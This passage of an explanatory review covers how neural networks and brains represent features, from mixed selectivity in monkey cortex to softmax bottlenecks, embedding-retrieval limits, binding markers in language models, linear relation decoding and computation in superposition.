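In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They estimated the dimensionality of the neural activity from the number of ways linear readouts could divide the task's conditions into two groups. Dimensionality was high because many neurons responded to nonlinear mixtures of task variables. It fell on trials where the monkeys made errors. This fits the idea that behaviour depends on the extra dimensions, although lapses of attention could have caused both the drop and the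 errors.

The amount of nonlinear mixing varies between recordings. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both regions, with somewhat more in the prefrontal cortex. This weakens the case that mixing is the dominant pattern, but mixing could still play a role in behaviour, because in the picture task a single additional neuron is enough if its signal is strong relative to the noise.

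### Flexibility and generalisation to new cases

When a layer makes every decision available to a linear readout, a readout learned on familiar combinations of features may no longer work on new ones. Let a and b be two features with the values +1 and −1, and let a layer store the vector (a, b, c·ab), where c sets the strength of the product. Suppose a readout learns to recognise a from examples in which b is always +1. The simplest such readout points from the example with a = −1 to the example with a = +1, so its weights are (1, 0, c). Its score is a(1 + c²) on the training examples and a(1 − c²) when b is −1.

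| Strength of product, c | Decisions available | Score on training cases | Score on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 0.5 | 16 | ±1.25 | ±0.75 |
| 1 | 16 | ±2 | 0 |

At c = 0 the four points form a square, and the readout works equally well on the new cases. At c = 1 they form a regular tetrahedron, with every pair of points equally far apart, and the readout cannot distinguish the new cases. At c = 0.5 the readout can make all 16 decisions and still generalises, but "exactly one is +1" is more prone to error because it depends on the weaker third number. If each number carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, reading a from its own number fails about three times in 100,000, while reading "exactly one" fails about 2% of the time.

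The brain appears to use a compromise of this kind. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys performing a task with several variables, some hidden. They called a variable abstract if a readout fitted on some task conditions could recognise it in others. In both brain regions, and in simulated networks, several variables were abstract at once, yet a linear readout could also decode many other groupings of the conditions. This geometry changed with events in the task and with the animals' performance.

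The balance between detailed and low-dimensional codes may also shift while an animal makes a single decision. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, prefrontal neurons first represented two numbers in detail, including their order. The activity then moved to a low-dimensional code for "same" or "different", which generalised to new pairs of numbers.

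Generalisation in the worked example depends on whether a change in a shifts the vector in the same direction for both values of b. The cosine of the angle between the two shifts is 1 for the square, 0.6 for c = 0.5 and 0 for the tetrahedron. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) used an average of such cosines, the parallelism score, to study small networks on a task with 12 rules. Each of the 64 versions of the task combined a logical, a sensory and a motor rule. Networks that had practised only single rules scored 31.5% on the full task, where chance is 25%. When networks practised both single rules and pairs, their parallelism score and their accuracy on the full task rose together. This correlation is weak evidence that the parallel geometry caused the generalisation, because almost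 anything that improves with practice would show it.

In networks that process images, higher dimensionality has been associated with better generalisation. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured the effective dimensionality of 568 network layers using 10,000 photographs. They then used each layer's activations to predict how neurons in monkey visual cortex responded to images not used to fit the prediction, and did the same for human brain scans. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted the responses better, even after the researchers controlled for depth and number of parameters. These layers also made new image categories easier to learn.

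This is consistent with the trade-off because the two kinds of study test different things. Learning a new category means fitting a new readout to examples of it, so more available distinctions help directly. Bernardi and colleagues instead tested an existing readout on conditions outside its training data. Elmoznino and Bonner also caution that architecture affects effective dimensionality independently of learning, and that effective dimensionality can change when activations are rescaled, so they mostly compared networks from one family.

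Width, the number of dimensions in a vector, is another possible confounder. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) found that text-embedding models, which turn documents into vectors for search, retrieve better when their vectors have a higher effective rank, a measure similar to effective dimensionality. But effective rank was closely correlated with width, so the result does not separate their effects.

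### The softmax bottleneck

The dimension limit also applies to a language model's output. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the final activations. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore equals the difference between their scores.

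Consider a model of width 2 with the tokens "boy", "girl", "boys" and "girls". Suppose one direction in its output weights represents female and the other plural, so the four weight vectors form a square. The scores of "girl" and "boys" then always add up to the same total as those of "boy" and "girls", and the probabilities obey

p(girl) × p(boys) = p(boy) × p(girls)

in every context. Now suppose a text leaves only "girl" and "boys" as possible next words, each equally likely. The model cannot express this. If it gave each of them 45%, the left side would be about 0.2, but the remaining 10% shared between the other two words gives a product of at most 0.0025. The most it can give both "girl" and "boys" is 25% each, the same as the other two. This is the "exactly one" problem again, since each of the two words has exactly one of the properties female and plural.

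A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 768 impose at least 49,231 independent constraints of this type, though most involve hundreds of tokens. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2018) described the limit using a table with one row for each context and one column for each token. The table of scores a model can produce has a rank (number of independent rows) of at most m, but they argued that the true probabilities of natural language need a table of much higher rank. They instead averaged the outputs of several softmax functions, which escapes the limit because it is a nonlinear step. This lowered the prediction error on two standard text collections.

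A model does not have to match the true probabilities exactly, so the bottleneck matters only as much as it worsens the model's predictions. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) linked the bottleneck to saturation, in which a small model's performance drops late in training and then plateaus. Models with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions tended to develop degenerate representations at this stage. The researchers also restricted the rank of the output weights in trained models, and prediction error rose noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. This test is stronger evidence because it changed only the output weights. It also suggests that the bottleneck matters much less for models several thousand dimensions wide.

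### Which sets of documents an embedding can return

Search systems based on embeddings face a similar limit, with documents in place of tokens. An embedding model turns the query and each document into a vector, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the largest inner product with the query's. If the vectors have two dimensions and the document vectors lie around a circle, any single document can come first. But the top two must be neighbours on the circle, so with 100 documents the system can return only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

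Four dimensions are enough for a query to pick out any pair of documents, however many documents there are. One construction places the documents on a circle and gives the one at angle t the vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√2. A query's score can then have two peaks around the circle, and a suitable query puts them at any two documents. Telling the scores apart can take high precision. With 100 evenly spaced documents, if the chosen two have one other between them, that one may score only about 0.000001 lower. A system that has to separate relevant from irrelevant documents at a fixed score of zero needs one more dimension. In general, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for all sets of k documents. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) applies the same result to models that fill in missing facts in databases, and raises the question of whether training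 could find such solutions.

A usable system needs a larger gap between scores. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, required every relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one, where γ is the margin and all vectors have length one. Two queries that return different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of vectors this far apart fit into a given number of dimensions. For an embedding of size m to return every set of k out of n documents,

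m ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With a million documents and a margin of 0.1, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000.

The researchers then tested the best that optimisation could achieve. Without using any text, they adjusted the query and document vectors directly to make every pair of documents the top two for some query. For each embedding size, they added documents until this failed.

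| Embedding size, m | Number of documents at which optimisation failed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 28 |
| 12 | 47 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 40 | 460 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fitted to these results predicts failure at about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. The last figure is an extrapolation to 90 times as many dimensions as any embedding in the experiment had.

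The curve depends heavily on the training method. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with up to 240 documents and compared two training objectives. With InfoNCE, the objective in the original experiment, the required size again grew with the number of documents. With a sigmoid objective, it stayed close to the theoretical minimum of five. InfoNCE divides a fixed total probability among all documents, and so penalises unequal scores for a query's relevant documents. The sigmoid objective treats each pair of query and document separately. The table above therefore shows what one training method achieves, which is far less than four dimensions allow.

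Bangachev and colleagues also proved that, for large collections, the best possible margin for sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), regardless of the number of dimensions. This margin is 0.05 for sets of 100 documents and 0.016 for sets of 1,000. The figures of 425 and 3,296 dimensions are based on a margin of 0.1, which no embedding can reach for sets this large. With the best possible margins, the formula gives at least 335 and about 1,900 dimensions.

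An embedding can come close to the best margin with a size proportional to k log(n/k), and no smaller rate of growth is enough. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 4,096 dimensions would be enough for sets of 1,000. The growth rate also applies to storing features if documents stand for features, the query vector for the activation vector, and the k relevant documents for the active features. Reading features linearly takes a width that grows almost as k² when the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, but only as k log(n/k) when the vector can be any function of the active set.

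Real embedding models fall far short of what their size allows. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. A small version contains only the 46 descriptions that answer a question. The researchers tested two models, cutting their vectors to different lengths. The table gives the share of correct answers that appeared in the top 100 results in the full version and in the top two in the small one.

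| Embedding size | Promptriever, full | Qwen3, full | Promptriever, small | Qwen3, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| 128 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| 512 | 5.4% | 3.3% | 27.0% | 16.1% |
| 1,024 | 12.8% | 4.6% | 38.0% | 17.8% |
| 4,096 | 18.9% | 4.8% | 54.3% | 19.0% |

Longer vectors do better, although shortening a vector also harms models that were not trained for it. But vector length cannot be the main reason for the failures on the small version, since directly optimised vectors solved it with 12 dimensions. The two models also differ by a factor of almost three at 4,096 dimensions. Another model, trained on the test questions themselves, put 85.5% of the correct answers in the top two with 32 dimensions. Training on similar questions with different content barely helped. The hard part seems to be learning a general rule that turns new text into suitable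 vectors.

Systems that do not compress each text into one short vector avoid much of the problem. BM25, an older method that matches words and in effect uses one dimension per word, found 93.6% of the answers in the full version, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 descriptions and the 1,000 questions together, answered every question correctly. It could compare each question with the words of each description, while an embedding model has to compute a document's vector before it receives the question.

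## How relations between things are represented

Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and a layer represents it by adding the directions for red, square, blue and circle. A picture of a blue square and a red circle has the same four features, so it produces the same vector, and no later layer can distinguish the two pictures. Making the directions perpendicular or the layer wider would not help, because the sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

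Language raises the same difficulty. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that adding up word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" the same vector as "dogs chase cats", and 4 − 7 the same vector as 7 − 4.

A network could avoid the problem by learning a separate feature for every combination, such as "red square", but 100 colours and 100 shapes would require 10,000 unrelated features. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows another weakness of this approach. A language has 10 names and 10 predicates, which form 100 sentences. One speaker knows the meaning of each sentence separately, while another knows the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both understand all 100 sentences, but if they learn a new name from a single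 sentence, only the speaker with the rule can understand that name with the other nine predicates.

### Tensor products and their cost

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a code that combines parts by a rule. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In the picture, the shapes can serve as roles and the colours as fillers. The tensor product of a filler and a role multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. The code for the whole picture is the sum of the tables for its objects. If red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), square is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1), the red square and blue circle give:

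| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 |

For the blue square and red circle, the ones are in the other two cells, so the two pictures now have different codes. To find the colour of the square, a later layer multiplies the table by the square vector, which picks out the "square" column, (1, 0), meaning red. This is a weighted sum, so a linear readout can do it. The readout is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, even if they overlap, for the same reason that a linear readout could separate the overlapping "cat" and "happy" directions. Building the table takes a nonlinear step because its entries are products, like the product f₁f₂ that made all 16 decisions about two features possible.

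With 100 perpendicular roles and 100 perpendicular fillers, the table has 10,000 entries. That is more than the width of many language models, but a network can compress the table, for example by multiplying the entries by a random matrix to produce a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each pair of role and filler then has its own nearly perpendicular direction. As with the random directions earlier, the noise in a reading depends on how many pairs are present at once, not on how many are possible, so pairs are easy to read when ten are present but not when 1,000 are.

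To test whether ordinary training leads to this kind of code, McCoy and colleagues trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. In most of these networks, an encoder compresses the list into a single vector and a decoder produces the output from that vector alone. The researchers fitted a compressed tensor-product formula to the encoder's vectors, then replaced those vectors with the formula's as input to the decoder.

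The best formula used a letter's position, counted from both ends of the list, as its role. Given its vectors, the decoder produced the entire output correctly more than 99% of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3% of the time in the other. When every letter had the same role, which amounts to adding up the letters, the substitution worked poorly except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

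Extra parameters do not explain the success, because a formula that identified each letter's role by its two neighbours did worse despite having 729 roles rather than 21. But a good fit does not show exactly which roles a network uses, because a formula that counts positions from both ends can also fit a code that counts from only one.

The researchers also reported good approximations in seven language models, using the vector at the full stop after a sentence or list. In one edit to the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject after the researchers had fitted it only to sentences with the word in other roles, which is close to what Evans's test requires.

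These tests provide less evidence about compression. The simplest sentences used 80 occupations as subjects or objects and 16 verbs, which makes 176 pairs of role and filler. Even the narrowest of the seven models has 1,600 dimensions, so each pair could have its own dimension.

### Binding markers in language models

A transformer can represent relations with much less capacity because it keeps a separate vector for each token. Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that language models add a marker to the vector for each name and country. "Alice" and "France" get one matching pair of markers, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get a different matching pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose marker matches his. Each extra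 person needs only one more pair of markers, however many names and countries the model can represent.

Adding markers to the token vectors is enough here only because those vectors stay separate. If a model added all four together, the sum would be the same whichever country went with Alice. Markers therefore suit attention, which can compare one token's vector with another's. Representing the pairings in a single vector for the whole sentence requires another operation, such as a tensor product.

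Feng and Steinhardt tested the markers by changing activations in the language model LLaMA-30b. They estimated the average difference between the second marker and the first from 500 samples. They then added this difference to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's, which should swap the two markers. The table shows how often the model's answers about each person still agreed with the original text.

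| Markers swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets restored the original matches, so accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Because the edits changed the answers as predicted, these results are much stronger evidence than a readout that merely finds the markers.

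The markers also carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, where guessing gives 33%, the researchers replaced the model's markers with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with markers from a task about fruits and 71% with markers from one about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for markers from the original task. It was only 47% with markers from short biographies, in which the attributes are several tokens long.

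Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the two families they studied, Pythia and LLaMA, and the swaps worked better in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the model bound the attribute directly to the entity, so the mechanism is not universal.

### Longer lists need more than position

Two or three pairs are an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The usual account of retrieval was that a model finds where the queried item comes in the list and fetches the answer from that place. To test it, the researchers ran a model on two texts about what people love:

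| Place in list | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: ale | Joe: ale |
| 2 | Joe: jam | Ann: pie |
| 3 | Pete: pie | Pete: jam |
| 4 | Tim: tea | Tim: tea |

The first text ends by asking what Tim loves, and the second by asking what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieved its answer, the researchers replaced the final token's vector in the first run with the one from the second run. If that vector carries Ann's place in the list, the answer should be "jam", which is second in the first text. If it carries her name, the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to the answer from the second text, the answer should be "pie".

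The model used all three signals, which were position, names and pointers. In lists of 20, position controlled the answer almost alone at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from nearby places in the list, so the position signal seems to blur in the middle, where names and pointers gave sharper signals. Pointers are particularly useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" because attention only covers the text so far. The model computes the vector for "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it cannot store "tea" in that vector.

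A formula combining the three mechanisms matched the answer probabilities of a small Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every answer the same probability. When the researchers inserted about 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the name signal weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

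The blurring fits another result from Feng and Steinhardt, who found that markers occupy a continuous subspace, so mixtures of markers also work as markers. When two markers were too close together, the model could not distinguish them and its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance when choosing between two people. If the markers for 20 groups share a small subspace, those in the middle might be too close together to distinguish.

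### Relations as offsets and linear maps

Models also learn relations during training, such as which city is the capital of which country. The weights must turn a vector for the subject, such as "France", into one for the object, "Paris". The simplest way is to add the same offset to every subject's vector. In word embeddings, "Paris" minus "France" plus "Spain" is close to "Madrid", so one offset roughly represents the relation.

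Multiplying a vector by a matrix can select one property and discard the others, which adding an offset cannot do. Suppose the vector for Miles Davis is the sum of "trumpet" and "American", and the vector for Cat Stevens is the sum of "guitar" and "British". A matrix can keep the instrument and remove the nationality, while adding an offset to both vectors leaves their nationalities in place. At a width of 4,096, an offset has 4,096 numbers and a full matrix has about 16.8 million, but these numbers are stored in the weights and take up no space in the activation vector.

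For some changes to a tensor-product code, the offset is exactly constant. If a letter's role is its position from the left, replacing Q with V at the start of a list adds the same vector whatever letters follow, because the code is a sum with a separate term for each letter. McCoy and colleagues express this as code(QMZ) − code(QS) + code(VS) = code(VMZ).

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a linear map can replace the model's own computation for a relation. The map has the form

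object vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

where W is a matrix and b is an offset. They took the subject vector from a middle layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the object vector from the last. For each relation, they measured how small changes in the subject vector changed the object vector, averaged the result over eight examples and scaled it up by a fixed factor.

The test set had about 11,000 examples of 47 relations, ranging from facts about famous people to the colours of fruit. The researchers kept only the examples that GPT-J answered correctly, about half. For 48% of relations, the linear map matched the model's answer for most subjects. It outperformed an offset alone in every category. It also did much better on the middle-layer vector than on the subject's initial word vector, so earlier layers must first add the relevant information about the subject.

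Every linear method did poorly on some other relations. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, none matched GPT-J on more than 6% of examples, although the model could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The methods tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly. The 48% figure is also somewhat generous, because it covers only facts the model knows and counts an answer as a match if its first token is right.

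A map may predict the model's answer without reflecting how the model works. To check this, the researchers used the map in reverse to calculate how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for the answer to become "guitar", and then made that change. Edits generally succeeded more often for relations with more accurate maps (a correlation of 0.84). For almost every relation, edits succeeded more often than the map correctly predicted the model's answers, so even an imperfect map can give a useful direction for changing the vector.

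### How often two terms occur together

Whether a relation has a good linear map depends strongly on the training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) took factual relations from the same collection and counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the published training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. They measured the quality of a linear map by the share of successful edits, and followed the OLMo models from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training.

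The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of times subject and object occurred together. The correlation was weaker for how often the subject appeared (0.66) or the object appeared (0.59). Above a certain average number of co-occurrences, the average success rate exceeded 90%:

| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
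| OLMo 7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |

Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good maps by then, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than total training. Model size appears to help too, since the larger OLMo model needed about a quarter as many exposures. A rare relation might therefore become linear if the training text mentioned it more often or if the model were larger. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size. The link with frequency is a correlation, because the researchers compared existing models without changing how often particular pairs occurred. Common relations may be easier to represent for other reasons.

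A model can know a relation without representing it linearly. After seeing five examples, OLMo 7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, but edits to the linear map succeeded 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text. At some stages of training, edits succeeded more often than the model answered correctly. For the countries that foods come from, edits succeeded 65% of the time when accuracy was 42%.

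Merullo and colleagues also tried to infer word frequencies from the quality of the maps. They fitted a predictor to OLMo 7B and applied it to GPT-J, where it estimated how often an object appeared in the training text to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor based on the model's answer probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates could be very poor. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the predictor gave 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The predictor was also barely better than guessing the average at predicting how often a subject and object occurred together. The link between frequency and linearity is therefore much clearer for whole relations than for single facts.

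### A graph that appears only in the prompt

Relations between words can also change within a single prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B long lists of ordinary words. They had placed the words on a graph, such as a square grid, a ring or a hexagonal grid, without regard to their meaning, and they did not describe the graph in the prompt. The list was a random walk between neighbouring words for the grids and a series of random pairs of neighbours for the ring.

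With enough context, the words' activation vectors came to resemble the graph, with neighbouring words close together. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced this result. The match generally improved as the text grew longer, but it varied between models and graphs, and sometimes it appeared early and then deteriorated, so there is no single context length at which it happens. For a grid of 16 words, a walk needs at least 28 words to cover all 24 links, and a random walk usually needs many more.

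This geometry could mean that the model has worked out the graph and uses it as a map, but a much simpler process could also produce it. Suppose ten words in a ring start with perpendicular vectors of length one, and half of each neighbour's original vector is then added to each word's vector. The cosine between neighbours is then 0.67, between words two steps apart it is 0.17, and between all others it is zero. If we plot the ten vectors along their two main axes of variation, they form a circle. Attention could cause this mixing by copying part of the previous word's vector, since in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour.

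Correct predictions also do not settle whether a model represents the graph, because once a word has appeared before, the model can copy whatever followed it last time, which is always a valid neighbour. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the task on grids of 9 and 16 words and measured the total probability that the models assigned to valid neighbours. Its plots mark the point at which copying becomes possible, since success after that point need not depend on a representation of the graph. A better test would use links that the text has shown in only one direction. If "apple" has been followed by "bird" but "bird" never by "apple", a model that represents the graph should still assign a high probability to "apple" after "bird", while one that copies earlier successors should not.

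*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* also found that models often could not use the new geometry flexibly, even when the vectors clearly matched the graph. This counts against the idea that the geometry is a general-purpose map. There is good evidence that the vectors rearrange to match the graph, but so far the rearrangement is weak evidence that the model can reason about the graph.

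### Circles, curves and the limits of counting directions

Some features do not have a single direction. In the earlier example, two language models represented the days of the week on a circle. A relation such as "the day after" is then simply a rotation by about 51 degrees, which one linear map can perform for all seven days. Adding the same offset to every day would not work, because the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions.

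A circle also makes it unclear how many features the layer represents. Suppose each input mentions exactly one day, all seven are equally likely, and they are evenly spaced on a circle in a plane. Measured along its own direction, the correct day reads 1 and the two closest days read 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies every day without error. A linear readout without a threshold explains only a third of the variance in whether a given day is present. The same two dimensions therefore have several possible densities:

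| What counts as a feature | Readable features | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The position on the circle as a whole | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each of the two coordinates | 2 | 1 |
| Each day, with a threshold | 7 | 3.5 |
| Each day, with a linear readout explaining 95% of variance | 0 | 0 |

The highest figure depends on the days never occurring together. If a layer adds the vectors for Monday and Wednesday, the result points towards Tuesday. The readout is then 1.25 for Tuesday and 0.78 for each of Monday and Wednesday, so the threshold picks Tuesday, even though it is absent.

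If a layer places counts from 0 to 100 along a straight line, a linear readout can recover the count or decide whether it is above 50. It cannot decide whether the count is exactly 50, because a single threshold cannot exclude the numbers on both sides. Bending the line into a half circle makes this possible, but the margin is tiny. The projection onto the direction for 50 is 1 for 50 itself and 0.9995 for 49 and 51. A curve through more dimensions can separate them better. For example, the six-dimensional vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t)/√3, where t is the count's angle on the half circle, still represents only the count but makes the gap between neighbouring numbers almost five times as large.

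Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several. If the network represents counts along a curve, the autoencoder might learn one direction for numbers around 10, another for numbers around 20, and so on. An autoencoder with a longer list of features could divide the same curve into smaller pieces, which is another reason not to estimate density from the length of the list.

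## Computing new features from packed ones

Some of the codes described so far contain products of features, such as the f₁f₂ that lets a linear readout make all 16 decisions about two features. For on-or-off features, this product is their conjunction, a new feature that is active only when both are. A layer can store "cat" and "happy" without storing "cat and happy", even if a readout can recover both features without interference. As in the "exactly one" example, a weighted sum's values for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as its values for each feature alone. For the conjunction, these totals are 1 and 0, so no weighted sum can equal it in all four cases. The best one, f₁/2 + f₂/2 − 1/4, is off by 1/4 in each case.

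A single ReLU neuron can compute the conjunction exactly:

f₁ AND f₂ = ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

The sum in brackets is −1 if neither feature is active, 0 if one is, and 1 if both are. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0 and leaves the other values unchanged. But with one neuron for each pair, a million features would require about 500 billion neurons.

### Sharing neurons between conjunctions

If only a few features are active at once, far fewer neurons are enough. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved this with a layer whose connections are random:

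1. Connect each feature to each neuron with probability q. A connection has weight 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs zero unless at least two of its connected features are active.
3. To read the conjunction of features A and B, average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are a million features and 100,000 neurons, and q is 0.1. Each feature connects to about 10,000 neurons, and each pair of features shares about 1,000. If only A and B are active, all their shared neurons output 1, so the reading for "A and B" is exactly 1. If A and C are active instead, about 100 of the 1,000 neurons shared by A and B also connect to C and output 1, so the reading is about 0.1 when it should be zero. If C and D are active, only about ten of the 1,000 connect to both, so the reading is about 0.01.

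The table shows how the average reading for "A and B" changes with the total number of active features.

| Active features, k | A and B both active | Only A active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The errors always push the reading up, and they come mainly from other active features that connect to the same neurons. With ten active features, a pair with only one active member gives a reading of 0.9, almost as high as when both members are active and nothing else is. Lowering q reduces this error, but each pair then shares fewer neurons, so the average becomes less reliable unless the layer is wider.

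To guarantee an error below ε for every pair and every allowed input, Hänni and colleagues need a width proportional to (log⁸ d)/ε² when k is fixed. This width grows very slowly with the number of features d, but it is very large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ d, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. If we ignore the unknown constant, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons for an error of 0.1, five times as many as a network with one neuron per pair would need.

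Most of that size is needed for the proof. In the example with 100,000 neurons, there is a more than 90% chance that no third feature connects to more than 20% of the neurons shared by any pair. If so, on any input with up to three active features, a false conjunction gives a readout of at most 0.4 and a true one gives at least 1. A threshold of 0.5 therefore classifies all 500 billion conjunctions correctly on every such input, which is about five million conjunctions per neuron.

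This example assumes that each feature reaches the layer as a separate number. If the input features are themselves in superposition, each neuron receives its 100,000 connected features through overlapping directions, and the small errors add up. The required width then grows as a power of d. Hänni and colleagues give it as √d in their theorem and d^(2/3) in their abstract, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 1,000 and 10,000 respectively for a million features.

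A low average error is weak evidence that a layer computes conjunctions. When two of a million features are active, only one of the 500 billion pairwise conjunctions is true, so a layer that always outputs zero gets all the others right. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the expected share of wrong outputs is below 10⁻²¹, but the layer still makes a mistake on most inputs.

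### Error correction between layers

A network that computes in several steps uses the results of one layer as inputs to the next, so small errors can grow. If each layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers, and a threshold of 0.5 would no longer be reliable. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute conjunctions with layers that correct errors. For each active feature, a correction layer writes +1 or −1 to a small random set of neurons. A staircase function built from ReLUs then rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number, removing any error that shifts the total by less than 1/3.

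With this correction, a network of width m can carry out many successive steps of logic on about m^1.5 features, though it may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. This again ignores logarithmic factors and assumes k is fixed. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so it is less certain than the single-layer result.

If later layers correct errors by removing small deviations in each feature separately, a small change to the activation vector should have little effect on the output. A change along one feature direction should also have more effect than an equally large change split between two, because each part of the split change is more likely to be small enough for later layers to remove. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found both patterns when they changed residual-stream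 activations. They estimated the feature directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. In a toy model with known features, their measure of the second pattern weakened as they rotated the tested directions away from the true ones. The results are consistent with error correction, but we don't know whether the estimated directions are the ones the language models use.

### Storing a million features and computing a million features

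Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compared the width a network needs to store d' conjunctions with the width it needs to compute them. When the number of conjunctions active at once is fixed, storing them takes a width proportional to log d', because the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. Computing them takes much more width, because the weights must also specify which inputs go with which output.

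The lower bound comes from counting functions. The conjunctions of d' pairs of features can be listed in d'! orders, and each order is a different function. If a single architecture can compute any of these functions given the right weights, each one needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(d'!) bits, or roughly d' log₂ d'. A layer that maps m numbers to m numbers has m² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, the width m must be at least of order √(d' log d').

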